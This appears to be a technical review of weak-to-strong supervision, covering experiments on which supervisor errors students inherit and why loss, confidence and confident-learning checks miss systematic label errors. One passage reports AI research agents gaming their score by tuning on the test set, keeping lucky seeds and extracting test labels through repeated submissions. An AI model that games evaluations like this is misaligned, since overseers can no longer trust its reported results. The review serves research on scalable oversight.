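Next, the team replaced these labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. Both sets of labels had the same number of errors and differed only in which items were labeled wrong.

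In the third version, they added varying amounts of random noise to the labels of the supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor without the noise, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own errors.

This outcome can still produce a good PGR. Suppose the supervisor's rule is right on 80% of questions, and flipping 10% of its labels at random lowers their accuracy to 74%. A student that recovers the rule scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR measured from the noisy labels is 6/16, or about 0.38. That would be a respectable result on many of the tasks above, yet the student has corrected none of the rule's errors.

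The result depends on the student having all the supervisor's features. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues again trained only linear classifiers, but the supervisor and student were different language models, each with its own features. The students outperformed their supervisors much as they did in full fine-tuning. A student also outperformed its supervisor on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labelled 56.6% of images correctly. A linear classifier on the features of a newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. Together, these three accuracies give a PGR of about 0.42.

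### The same accuracy with different items wrong

The second test returns to fine-tuned language models and the language datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same error rate as a real small model. They started from the true labels and flipped

- random items,
- the longest items, by number of characters,
- the shortest items,
- the items on which the ceiling model (the strong model trained on true labels) was least confident, or
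- the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

These labels were all equally accurate, but PGR varied widely between them. Random errors did little harm. Which labels were wrong also affected how much methods such as the confidence loss helped.

The type of error also affected the course of training. With a real small model as supervisor, students often improved for a while and then began to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the longest items were mislabeled, and often kept improving throughout when the errors were random. The random errors serve as a control for the overfitting described above, since they show that accuracy need not fall just because training is long or many labels are wrong. The small models' natural errors fell somewhere between the two planted kinds, because students could learn them, but more slowly than a rule about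 length.

The planted length errors differ from those of the judge that follows length, whose verdicts on pairs of very unequal length carry no information about quality. The planted errors reverse the correct label on every long item, so a student that could identify the affected items could recover every correct answer. To copy these labels, the student has to work out the right answer and reverse it if the item is long. A linear student with one feature for quality and one for length could not do this, because it would need the product of the two. The language models still learned it quickly. The judge's rule is simpler because it ignores quality in the very unequal pairs, so a language model would probably learn it at least as fast. Burns and colleagues did not test such a judge.

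### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the last test, the team used the errors of real small models and changed only how easily the student could copy them. They added a sentence to every prompt, giving the supervisor's verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") and asking the student what it thought. The student could then match its supervisor by repeating one word.

Average PGR for plain training was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. The spread with the confidence loss is wide because it still gave a clear improvement on several tasks but achieved little on most.

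This is the paper's most direct evidence that ease of copying matters in itself, because the weak labels were as accurate as before and wrong on the same items. But it is an extreme case, since the prompts contained the supervisor's verdict in both training and testing, and the student never had to learn when its supervisor goes wrong. A model trained on human judgements would usually have to predict the judgement from the item. The experiment shows what happens when that prediction is perfect and effortless, but not how well a real model would predict.

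The table separates the errors that small models made naturally from those that the experimenters planted.

| Experiment | Wrong labels | Result of plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Natural errors of small models | PGR often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Reward modelling | Natural errors of small models | PGR about 0.1; accuracy falls within one epoch when the gap is large |
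| SciQ, supervisor with k features | Planted: the student has all the supervisor's features | Student barely better than its supervisor |
| SciQ, random flips | Planted at the same error rate | Student far more accurate than its labels |
| SciQ, 300 features plus noise | Planted rule with random errors added | Student returns to the accuracy of the rule |
| Longest items flipped | Planted at the error rate of a small model | Student learns the errors much faster than natural ones |
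| Verdict in the prompt | Natural errors, made trivial to copy | PGR 0.002 |

The experiments with natural errors show that students copy some of the errors small models make, and those with planted errors show that the arrangement of errors can determine whether a student improves on its supervisor at all. Neither group shows how much of a small model's error follows rules, or which rules. The team also did not benchmark detectors on the planted errors, so these experiments do not measure how many such errors a check on loss, confidence or agreement would miss.

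### Later work on open models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies the same arrangement with models that anyone can download. Following an earlier reproduction on open models by Scherlis and colleagues (2024), the researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Before training, they measured how similar each student's answers were to its supervisor's, to test whether similarity predicted the gain. According to Li and Cai, they found that the gain depends on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. This fits the results on planted errors, since a student that already shares a supervisor's mistake has no basis for correcting it. But the researchers planted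 no errors, and the 12 pairs differ in many ways besides the errors they make.

*Trust Functions* includes results for plain training on weak labels in two families of open models. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks. "Before" means before any training on the task.

| Supervisor | Student | Before | Weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
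| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

PGR can be high even for a student that learned almost nothing from its supervisor. OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 0.83 by the usual formula, but it was already 30 points more accurate than its supervisor before training, and the weak labels added only 0.9 points where true labels would have added 7.4. *Trust Functions* therefore measures progress from the untrained student as a share of the gain from true labels, which gives 12% for OLMo2-13B and 87% for Qwen3-14B. By this measure, the larger OLMo2 student gained less from weak labels than the smaller one (12% against 48%), while the two Qwen3 students gained about equally. These figures do not measure agreement with the supervisor, so they neither confirm nor contradict the finding that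 larger students copy fewer mistakes.

Other studies confirm that weak labels can limit a student's performance. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report significant overfitting to wrong labels in three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. They also warn that removing the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student generalises badly to hard ones. A comparison of students trained on filtered and unfiltered labels may therefore reflect differences in the questions as well as in the error rate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines error bounds with experiments on language models and likewise advises against excessive training on weak labels.

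*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that mixing a biased pretrained model with biased weak labels generally cannot produce the right function, however much data there is. In the accompanying experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. This result fits the argument but does not by itself show that the student copied its supervisors, because a student can also fail to learn when its labels contain too little information.

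*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain training often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data differed from the supervisors' training data. This agrees with the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which a student can do worse than its supervisor when the two learn from different mixes of items.

All of these studies used the errors their supervisors happened to make. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats the concern about errors that are easy to learn, but it does not test a deliberately misaligned supervisor, for lack of a dataset with malicious human labels.

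### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents did research on weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task used pairs of chat answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

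A PGR that high is weak evidence that the student no longer inherits its supervisor's errors, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and were in effect tuning on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some recovered test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which let them score well without using the supervisor or the student's own knowledge. This is why the team reserved mathematics and coding for checking ideas that the agents had found on chat.

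In those checks, the best idea worked on both tasks. A second idea worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student predictions it depended on were much weaker. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough for the method to work.

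The project tested many training methods on the natural errors of one supervisor and one student. It did not vary which labels were wrong, so it can't show whether a method that removed these errors would also remove the errors of a judge that bases its labels on length. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy.

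### Natural errors compared with random ones

Two studies from 2026 examine the errors themselves more closely, but in both the labeller is a large general model and the student is a smaller, specialised one.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used a large language model to label the names of people, places and other entities in training texts, trained the smaller XLM-RoBERTa on those labels, and compared the two models' errors on the test texts. When the trained model marked only part of a name, the large language model had also made an error at that place 81% of the time. The figure was 79% for names that the trained model missed entirely, 63% for names that it invented, and 55% for names that it assigned to the wrong type.

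These percentages suggest that the student inherits some kinds of error more than others. They may overstate the copying, however, because some names are hard for any model. Separating copying from difficulty would also require training a student on true labels and counting how many of its errors occur on the same examples.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared natural with random errors at the same error rate, which is closer to what Burns and colleagues did. Their labeller was BiomedCLIP, a general medical image model with about 400 million parameters. In the cleanest of their three comparisons, the task was to detect cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue, and BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of them. They measured the student's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with cancer above a random image without cancer.

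| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1,000 verified labels | 0.936 |
| The same, plus 50,000 labels with 27.2% random errors | 0.958 |
| The same, plus 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels | 0.854 |

Adding labels with random errors improved the student, while adding equally accurate labels from BiomedCLIP made it much worse. The student scored 0.970 when trained on 5,000 verified labels alone, and its score fell to 0.954, 0.937 and 0.874 when Xu and colleagues added 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels. One would expect this decline from errors that do not cancel out.

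On photographs of skin lesions, the gap was similar or larger, between 0.08 and 0.20. But BiomedCLIP had sorted the lesions only into malignant and benign, while the student had to distinguish eight diagnoses, so the gap reflects the missing detail in the labels as well as the pattern of the errors.

On chest X-rays the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels beat labels with random errors by about 0.03 to 0.04. The X-ray task has 15 separate labels, most of them rare. If a disease appears in 2% of 5,000 images, 100 images show it, and flipping labels at the study's rate of 28.3% leaves about 72 of these correctly marked alongside roughly 1,390 false positives. Random errors cancel out given enough data, but 5,000 images are too few. BiomedCLIP had only sorted the X-rays into normal and abnormal, which is crude but still gives some information about most diseases. Whether random or systematic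 errors do more harm therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

Xu and colleagues also varied the student on the lymph-node images, using six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters. When weak labels dominated the training data, all six ended with an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. Larger students had begun to avoid repeating their supervisor's errors in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, but they did not do so here. However, Xu and colleagues tested a far narrower range of sizes, and most of their networks had been pretrained on everyday photographs, which would have taught them little about cancer cells and so given them little basis for departing from the labels.

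## Why loss and training-dynamics checks pass these errors

Most of the students described so far learned from all their weak labels, including the wrong ones. In the literature on noisy labels, the most common tool for removing wrong labels is the training loss. The loss on a label is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives it. A label that the student would not have predicted has a high loss, and the small-loss rule discards it.

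### The small-loss rule as a procedure

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, write the rule out as an algorithm. For each small batch of training examples, the trainer

1. ranks the examples by the student's current loss,
2. updates the student on the share R with the lowest loss, and
3. ignores the rest.

The trainer lowers R, the share of examples the student trains on, after each pass through the data (an epoch). A common schedule is R = 1 − min(τT/Tₖ, τ), where T is the number of epochs completed, τ is the share of labels thought to be wrong, and Tₖ is the epoch at which R stops falling. With τ = 20% and Tₖ = 10, the student trains on all the examples at first, on 90% of them after five epochs, and on 80% from the tenth epoch onwards. The trainer has to supply τ, which is hard to estimate when errors are instance-dependent.

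The schedule starts gently because networks fit regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, as Arpit and colleagues observed in 2017.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for a small convolutional network with two classes. Each input has one patch containing a signal, which is the same for every item except for a plus or minus sign that gives the true class, and one patch of random numbers that differ from item to item. Labels flip at random, at a fixed rate below one half for each class. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal and assigns every item to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled items then have a loss of at most ln 2 (0.69) and mislabelled items a loss of at least ln 2, so ranking by loss separates them. In the second stage, the network fits some of the wrong labels by memorising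 their random patches, and ranking by loss no longer separates the two groups.

The proof only holds if the wrong labels have nothing in common except being wrong. Labels from the judge that follows length would add a second shared signal, which the network could learn in the first stage along with the true one.

### The two judges under the small-loss rule

The judge with random errors favours the better answer in 80% of its labels. A student that has learned this rate and can recognise the better answer gives each right label a probability of 0.8 and each wrong label 0.2, so the losses are 0.22 and 1.61. Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest loss therefore removes all the errors.

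A student that has learned the length judge's rule can predict all of the judge's labels. It predicts that the longer answer will win in the 4,000 very unequal pairs and that the better answer will win in the other 6,000. Suppose it gives every label a probability of about 0.99. Each label then has a loss of about 0.01, whether right or wrong, and the ranking by loss depends on tiny differences. If these differences are random, the 2,000 labels that the trainer drops include about 400 of the wrong ones. The remaining 8,000 labels then contain about 1,600 errors, which is still an error rate of 20%.

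The differences may not be random, because a student may learn length well before quality, as the linear student in the earlier example did. Suppose that at this point the student gives 0.99 to the labels in the unequal pairs and 0.8 to the rest. The trainer then drops labels only from the 6,000 pairs that the judge labelled correctly. The 2,000 errors remain among 8,000 labels, so the error rate rises to 25%. A second round with the same pattern would raise it to 31%.

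| What the student has learned | Loss of right labels, unequal pairs | Loss of wrong labels | Loss of labels, other 6,000 pairs | Error rate after dropping 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality but not length | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Both equally well | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 20% |
| Length better than quality | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 25% |

The rule works perfectly in the first row, so its success depends on what the student knows when the trainer ranks the labels. Ranking early is safer against random errors because the student hasn't yet memorised them. With the length judge, however, the student may be in the third row early in training. A pretrained student might start in the first row if it already recognises good answers, which is a reason to measure the loss before any training on the weak labels.

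Once the student has learned the length rule, loss can't separate right from wrong labels within the unequal pairs. At best, all 2,000 dropped labels would come from those pairs. About half of them would be wrong, leaving about 1,000 errors among the remaining 8,000 labels, or 12.5%. But this would require the unequal pairs to be harder for the student than the others, and for this judge they are the easiest.

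### Adaptive thresholds and second chances

Two refinements of the small-loss rule address weaknesses in it. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Patel and Sastry, 2021) removes the need to know the error rate. For each class in each batch, the method computes the average probability that the network gives to the labels of that class, and keeps a label only if its probability is at least one standard deviation above that average. The threshold therefore changes as the network learns.

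This would make the problem worse for the student in the third row of the table. With 40% of the probabilities at 0.99 and 60% at 0.8, the average is 0.876 and the standard deviation 0.093, so the threshold is about 0.97. Only labels in the unequal pairs pass, and half of those are wrong. Real probabilities would be more spread out, but the method would still favour the labels that the student predicts most confidently.

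Patel and Sastry assume that, for each true class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. The length judge easily meets this condition, since it labels 80% of each class correctly. They also say they do not consider errors that depend on an item's features. The errors they planted were symmetric or class-dependent. But they also used Clothing1M, a set of clothing images from the web with about 40% wrong labels, and they describe its errors as close to feature-dependent.

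The small-loss rule can also discard correct labels. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that an example may have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group from which the network has learned little. They average each example's loss over several epochs, reduce the influence of extreme values, and then subtract a larger amount the less often the network has trained on that example. This gives rarely used examples another chance to be selected for training. If an example's loss then falls, its label was probably right.

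With the length judge, this method could recover some of the correct labels that the small-loss rule drops from the 6,000 ordinary pairs. The error rate might fall from 25% back towards 20%, but the method cannot find the wrong labels, because their loss is already low. Xia, Liu and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of planted error, one of them instance-dependent. They kept the error rates at 20% and 40% so that correct labels would remain the most common in each class.

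### Scores over the course of training

Some detectors follow each label through training instead of relying on a single loss value, in the hope that a wrong label will show signs of being wrong even if the student eventually fits it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes such detectors by three choices: whether the model trains on the item it is scoring, how the detector measures disagreement between the model and the label, and how it combines measurements from different epochs.

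Apart from the loss, the usual measure of disagreement is the margin, which is the model's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. The margin rises with p, while the loss, −ln p, falls. For verdicts on pairs of answers, the two measures therefore rank the labels identically within any one epoch, and can differ only when the detector averages over epochs.

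Three further scores compare the student's predictions with the label across epochs. One is the number of epochs in which the prediction differs from the label, and another is the first epoch in which they match. The forgetting count is the number of times the student predicts the label in one epoch but not in the next. Loss variance measures how much an example's loss varies across epochs.

If the student learns the length rule before the first measurement, none of these scores can find the errors, because its predictions match every label from the start. The result changes if the student learns the rule late. Suppose it judges all pairs by quality for the first three of ten epochs, giving the better answer a probability of 0.8, and then gives every label a probability of 0.99 from the fourth epoch on.

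| Score over ten epochs | Rule learned at the start, any label | Rule learned in epoch 4, right label | Rule learned in epoch 4, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the last epoch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Average margin | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Epochs with a different prediction | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First epoch with the same prediction | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Forgetting count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
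| Variance of the loss | 0 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The averages, the mismatch count, the first match and the variance would still pick out the wrong labels, but the final loss and the forgetting count would not, because the student learns each wrong label once and keeps it. The forgetting count would rise only if the student switched back and forth between judging by quality and judging by length.

The natural errors of small models may fall into this late category, since the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments often improved for a while before they began to copy their supervisors' errors. The same students picked up the planted length errors much sooner, which would have left less time to detect a difference. Even with enough time, a correct label on a difficult pair may also produce a late match and a high average loss, so a trainer who drops such labels loses some of the most useful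 examples.

Some students, such as the reward models of Burns and colleagues, train for only one epoch, so the trainer gets only one loss reading per example unless they save copies of the student during training and measure every label on each copy. That single reading will be low if the student has already learned the rule by the time it sees the example.

### Which items the rule selects

Berthon and colleagues show in a small experiment how instance-dependent errors can distort small-loss selection. Their data are points in three concentric rings, one for each class. The chance of a wrong label averages 40% and increases from the bottom of the picture to the top. After ten epochs of training with the small-loss rule, the half of the points with the lowest loss came mostly from the cleaner, lower region. The network avoided many wrong labels, but it was learning from only part of the picture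 and would later have to classify points from all of it.

Selection that favoured the clean region would help with the length judge, because leaving out the very unequal pairs removes every error. In the rings, selection favours the clean region because labels in the noisy part are hard to predict, which keeps their loss high. The length judge's labels are easiest to predict in the very unequal pairs, where half of them are wrong, so selection would favour those pairs instead.

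Many instance-dependent errors fall on items that are hard for a model. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, the model tended to be more uncertain about items that were mislabelled more often. Such errors leave some trace in the loss. Xia, Lu and colleagues plotted the losses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 30% instance-dependent errors. The share of correct labels fell almost steadily as the loss rose, but some low-loss examples still had wrong labels.

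### The sample sieve

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared symmetric and instance-dependent errors on the same photographs. It found that, with 40% of the labels wrong, instance-dependent errors were more likely to cause overfitting. By the end of ordinary training, the losses no longer separated correct labels from wrong ones well.

In their experiments, selection by loss helped only at the lowest error rate. With instance-dependent errors at a rate of 20%, co-teaching, the two-network version of the small-loss rule, reached 88.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 87.2% for plain training. Co-teaching did worse than plain training at the higher rates, with 69.5% against 75.2% at a 40% error rate and 34.6% against 44.6% at 60%.

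Cheng and colleagues propose a sieve with two parts. The first sets a separate threshold for each item instead of dropping a fixed share of labels. It keeps a label if its loss is below the average loss of all the labels the item could have had. The second part is an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, to counter the drop in confidence that wrong labels usually cause when they contradict the main pattern. The sieve reached 89.5%, 82.8% and 79.7% at the three error rates, so it was far more robust to these errors than Co-teaching.

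With two possible labels, the first part passes a label exactly when the student gives it a probability above one half, since its loss is then below the average of the two. If the student has learned quality but not length, the sieve removes all 2,000 of the length judge's errors and nothing else. Once the student has learned the length rule, every label passes and the error rate stays at 20%. The small-loss rule can produce a worse rate, 25%, because it has to drop a fixed number of labels. The term that rewards confidence does not protect against these errors, because the student is already confident in the wrong labels.

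Cheng and colleagues prove that the sieve can separate right from wrong labels perfectly, given enough data and capacity. The proof assumes that every item is more likely to receive its true label than any particular wrong one. A supervisor with 20% random errors satisfies this assumption, because every item receives its true label with probability 0.8. The length judge violates it on 2,000 pairs, which have zero probability of receiving their true label. They acknowledge that their method may be unable to use items with extreme noise and suggest removing such items by other means, but the trainer would first have to identify them.

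The way researchers introduce errors also affects how far these results apply. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a common method that gives each item its own probability of a wrong label, then projects its features onto randomly drawn vectors to get a probability for each class. Cheng and colleagues generated their instance-dependent errors in much the same way. These errors depend on the features, but chance decides whether a given item gets a wrong label. A rule like the length judge's is deterministic, and the main experiments on the sieve, the adaptive threshold and the uncertainty-aware selection include no errors of that kind.

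### Detectors on random, concentrated and human errors

Pickler and colleagues measured how well detectors find wrong labels, whereas most earlier work had reported the accuracy of the final classifier. Each detector flags as many labels as there are errors, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. At an error rate of 20%, random flagging misses 80% of them. The table compares the loss in the last epoch with the most consistent method they found, which averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and then takes the margin.

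| Labels | Error rate | Missed by last-epoch loss | Missed by margin of averaged probabilities | Missed by random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong class per true class | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 20% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong class per true class | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 80% |
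| CIFAR-10N Aggregate, human labels | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N Worse, human labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 60% |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 62% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 81% |

The two rows for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, give the cleanest comparison because the images, the network and the error rate are the same. When all the errors for a class went to one other class, the last-epoch loss missed almost half of them, four times as many as with random errors. Part of the reason is that a calibrated student gives a concentrated error a probability of 0.2 and therefore a loss of 1.6, which is easy to confuse with the loss of a correct label on a difficult image. If the errors are spread over the other 99 classes, each wrong label has a probability of about 0.002 and a loss of 6.2, which stands out.

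The margin recovers much of the difference because it compares the given label with the most likely other class, and for a concentrated error the true class is still more likely than the given label. The margin has no such advantage with the length judge, because a student that has learned the rule assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer.

CIFAR-10N contains human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The Aggregate version combines several people's labels, while the Worse version uses a wrong label wherever someone gave one. The 33.9% of errors missed in Aggregate can't be compared directly with the 9.0% missed among random errors, because the error rates differ between rows and rare errors are harder to pick out. The comparison is fairer for Worse, where 15.8% of errors were missed at an error rate of 40%. Random errors on the same photographs gave almost the same result at error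 rates of 20% and 50% (9.0% and 8.5% missed), so the higher figure for Worse probably reflects how the human errors are distributed. The benchmark doesn't show whether people made those mistakes by following a rule or because some photographs are ambiguous.

Tracking a label through training helped on all four sets with natural errors, but not equally. On the Aggregate labels, counting the epochs in which the model's prediction differed from the label missed 23.8% of the errors, while recording the first epoch in which they matched missed 47.1%. One early match, which can happen by chance, is enough to make a wrong label look good on the second score. Pickler and colleagues included no planted errors that depend on an item's features.

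### Wrong labels that lose their high loss

The closest published test of errors that are easy to fit comes from Islam and colleagues. They degraded the photographs in CIFAR-10, for example by lowering the contrast or adding visual noise, and had four image classifiers label the degraded versions. For each photograph, they took the training label from one classifier chosen at random. They compared these labels with an existing set that imperfect classifiers had produced from the original photographs. The figures below are accuracies on correctly labelled test images. DivideMix, the third method, sorts the labels into low-loss and high-loss groups and treats the high-loss group as unlabelled.

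| Source of the errors | Student trains on | Error rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | Originals | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Very low contrast | Originals | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Very low contrast | Degraded images | 47.3% | 51.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderate visual noise | Originals | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

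Co-teaching went from slightly better than plain training to much worse, although the error rate was nearly the same. Islam and colleagues attribute this to "attractor classes", which collect wrong labels from many other classes. At very low contrast, the share of photographs labelled "cat" rose by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the photographs with that label showed cats. With the imperfect classifiers, the largest increase for any class was 8 points. A dog photographed at very low contrast can look like a black cat, so the wrong label fits the picture and the student learns it easily. The small-loss rule then keeps the wrong label and may discard a correct one that is harder to learn.

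The further fall to 22.1% when the student trained on the degraded images supports this explanation. But Co-teaching also did badly with the original photographs, where the student could see the dog clearly, so the concentration of labels in one class must itself cause some of the harm. Ambiguity in the originals does not explain the failures, because they remained when Islam and colleagues kept only photographs that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the degradation.

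These failures appeared only at high error rates. At an error rate of about 20%, Co-teaching trained on the original images reached 82.4% to 84.3% accuracy with the degraded-image labels, compared with 82.3% with the labels from imperfect classifiers. The length judge's overall error rate is also about 20%, but its rate in the unequal pairs is 50%. The average error rate over the whole dataset may therefore be a poor guide to whether the small-loss rule will work. The settings that most resembled human uncertainty were also mild, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect attractor classes in ordinary human labels.

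Islam and colleagues report the accuracy of the trained students but not the share of wrong labels that the selection kept, and all their training experiments used photographs. A more direct test would be to run each detector on the language datasets in which Burns and colleagues mislabelled the longest items, and count the wrong labels it keeps.

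## Why confidence and agreement checks pass these errors

The errors a loss check finds depend on what the student has learned by the time the trainer measures the loss. A trainer can also look for wrong labels by checking how confident the supervisor was, what a separate model predicts for each item, or whether the supervisor or a second supervisor gives the same label again. These checks find many ordinary errors, but they provide little evidence of a mistake when the supervisor confidently applies a wrong rule.

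### The supervisor's own confidence

The simplest confidence check ranks the weak labels by the supervisor's confidence in them and keeps the top n. The judge that follows length may be most confident about the pairs with very unequal lengths. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 on those 4,000 pairs and 0.7 on the other 6,000. A trainer who keeps the most confident half of the labels gets all 4,000 unequal pairs and 1,000 of the others. These 5,000 labels include all 2,000 errors, so the check raises the error rate from 20% to 40%.

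This judge's average confidence is 0.8 (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7), the same as its accuracy, so comparing the two averages would not reveal a problem. A stricter calibration check would group the labels by stated confidence and compare each group's accuracy with that confidence. It would expose this judge, because only half of the labels it gave with 0.95 confidence are right.

A judge can be well calibrated and still be confidently wrong about one group of items. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 labels at a confidence of 0.95, and 38,000 of them are right. The judge is perfectly calibrated at that level, but all 2,000 errors may fall among 4,000 pairs that are very unequal in length, where its accuracy is only 50%. Calibration is measured as an average over all items with the same stated confidence, so it can hide low accuracy in a small group. Recalibrating the judge doesn't help, because the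 usual methods for two-way verdicts change the confidence values but keep their order, so the n most confident labels stay the same. To find the bad group, the trainer would have to suspect that length matters and have true labels to measure accuracy separately for equal and unequal pairs.

The student's confidence in a weak label contains the same information as its loss on that label, so a confidence check fails in the same way as the small-loss rule.

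### Confident learning

A model can memorise a wrong label it was trained on, which hides the error from a loss check. Confident learning avoids this by using out-of-sample predictions. The trainer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and records the probabilities it gives for the fifth. The trainer repeats this for each part, so every item gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

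The next step turns these predictions into a table of suspected errors. For each class j, Northcutt and colleagues set a threshold

tⱼ = the average of p̂(j; x) over all items x labelled j,

where p̂(j; x) is the predicted probability of class j. An item labelled i goes into row i and column j of the table if p̂(j; x) reaches tⱼ, and if more than one class reaches its threshold, j is the most probable of them. Items on the diagonal have labels that look right, and the rest are suspected errors. Separate thresholds prevent a class about which the model is overconfident from attracting too many items.

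If half of the labels from the judge with random errors favour the first answer, a calibrated predictor that recognises the better answer gives it a probability of 0.8. Of the 5,000 labels that favour the first answer, about 4,000 are right and receive 0.8, and about 1,000 are wrong and receive 0.2. The threshold is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When a label is wrong, the other answer has a probability of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the table flags the error.

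If the judge chooses answers by length and the predictor has learned this rule, the predictor gives every label a probability of about 0.99 without having seen it, because the rule also applies to new pairs. The threshold is then 0.99, while the other answer has a probability of 0.01.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge that follows length |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each class | 0.68 | 0.99 |
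| Label favours first answer, prediction agrees | about 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Label favours first answer, prediction favours second | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Label favours second answer, prediction favours first | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Label favours second answer, prediction agrees | about 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual errors | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Real predictions vary more than this, so the second column would contain a few suspected errors. These would be labels that the predictor predicted incorrectly, such as those for pairs near the point where the judge switches from quality to length, and the judge would not necessarily have got them wrong.

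A predictor that has learned length better than quality produces an equally misleading table. If it gives 0.99 to the labels in the unequal pairs and 0.8 to the rest, the threshold for each class is about 0.88. The 6,000 ordinary pairs clear neither threshold and drop out of the table, and the 4,000 unequal pairs land on the diagonal. Northcutt and colleagues then scale the counts to match the number of labels in each class. Scaling leaves the zeros in the cells for suspected errors unchanged, so the estimated error rate for the whole dataset is zero.

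The method assumes class-dependent errors, which Northcutt and colleagues consider reasonable for many datasets. If the assumption holds, a better predictor makes the table more accurate. A model can then learn only how often each class is mislabeled, so even the best possible predictor gives 0.8 to the better answer in every pair, and the wrong labels stand out. With the length judge, however, the table empties as the model gets better at predicting the labels, so more data and a larger predictor would make the errors harder to find.

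Confident learning can find some errors that follow a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were labelled as the broader class "projectile". The method can detect a confusion like this as long as the predictor still recognises the missiles. Likewise, a predictor that recognised quality but could not use length would flag all 2,000 of the length judge's errors. The method accepts predictions from any model, so a trainer who already suspected a length bias could choose such a predictor.

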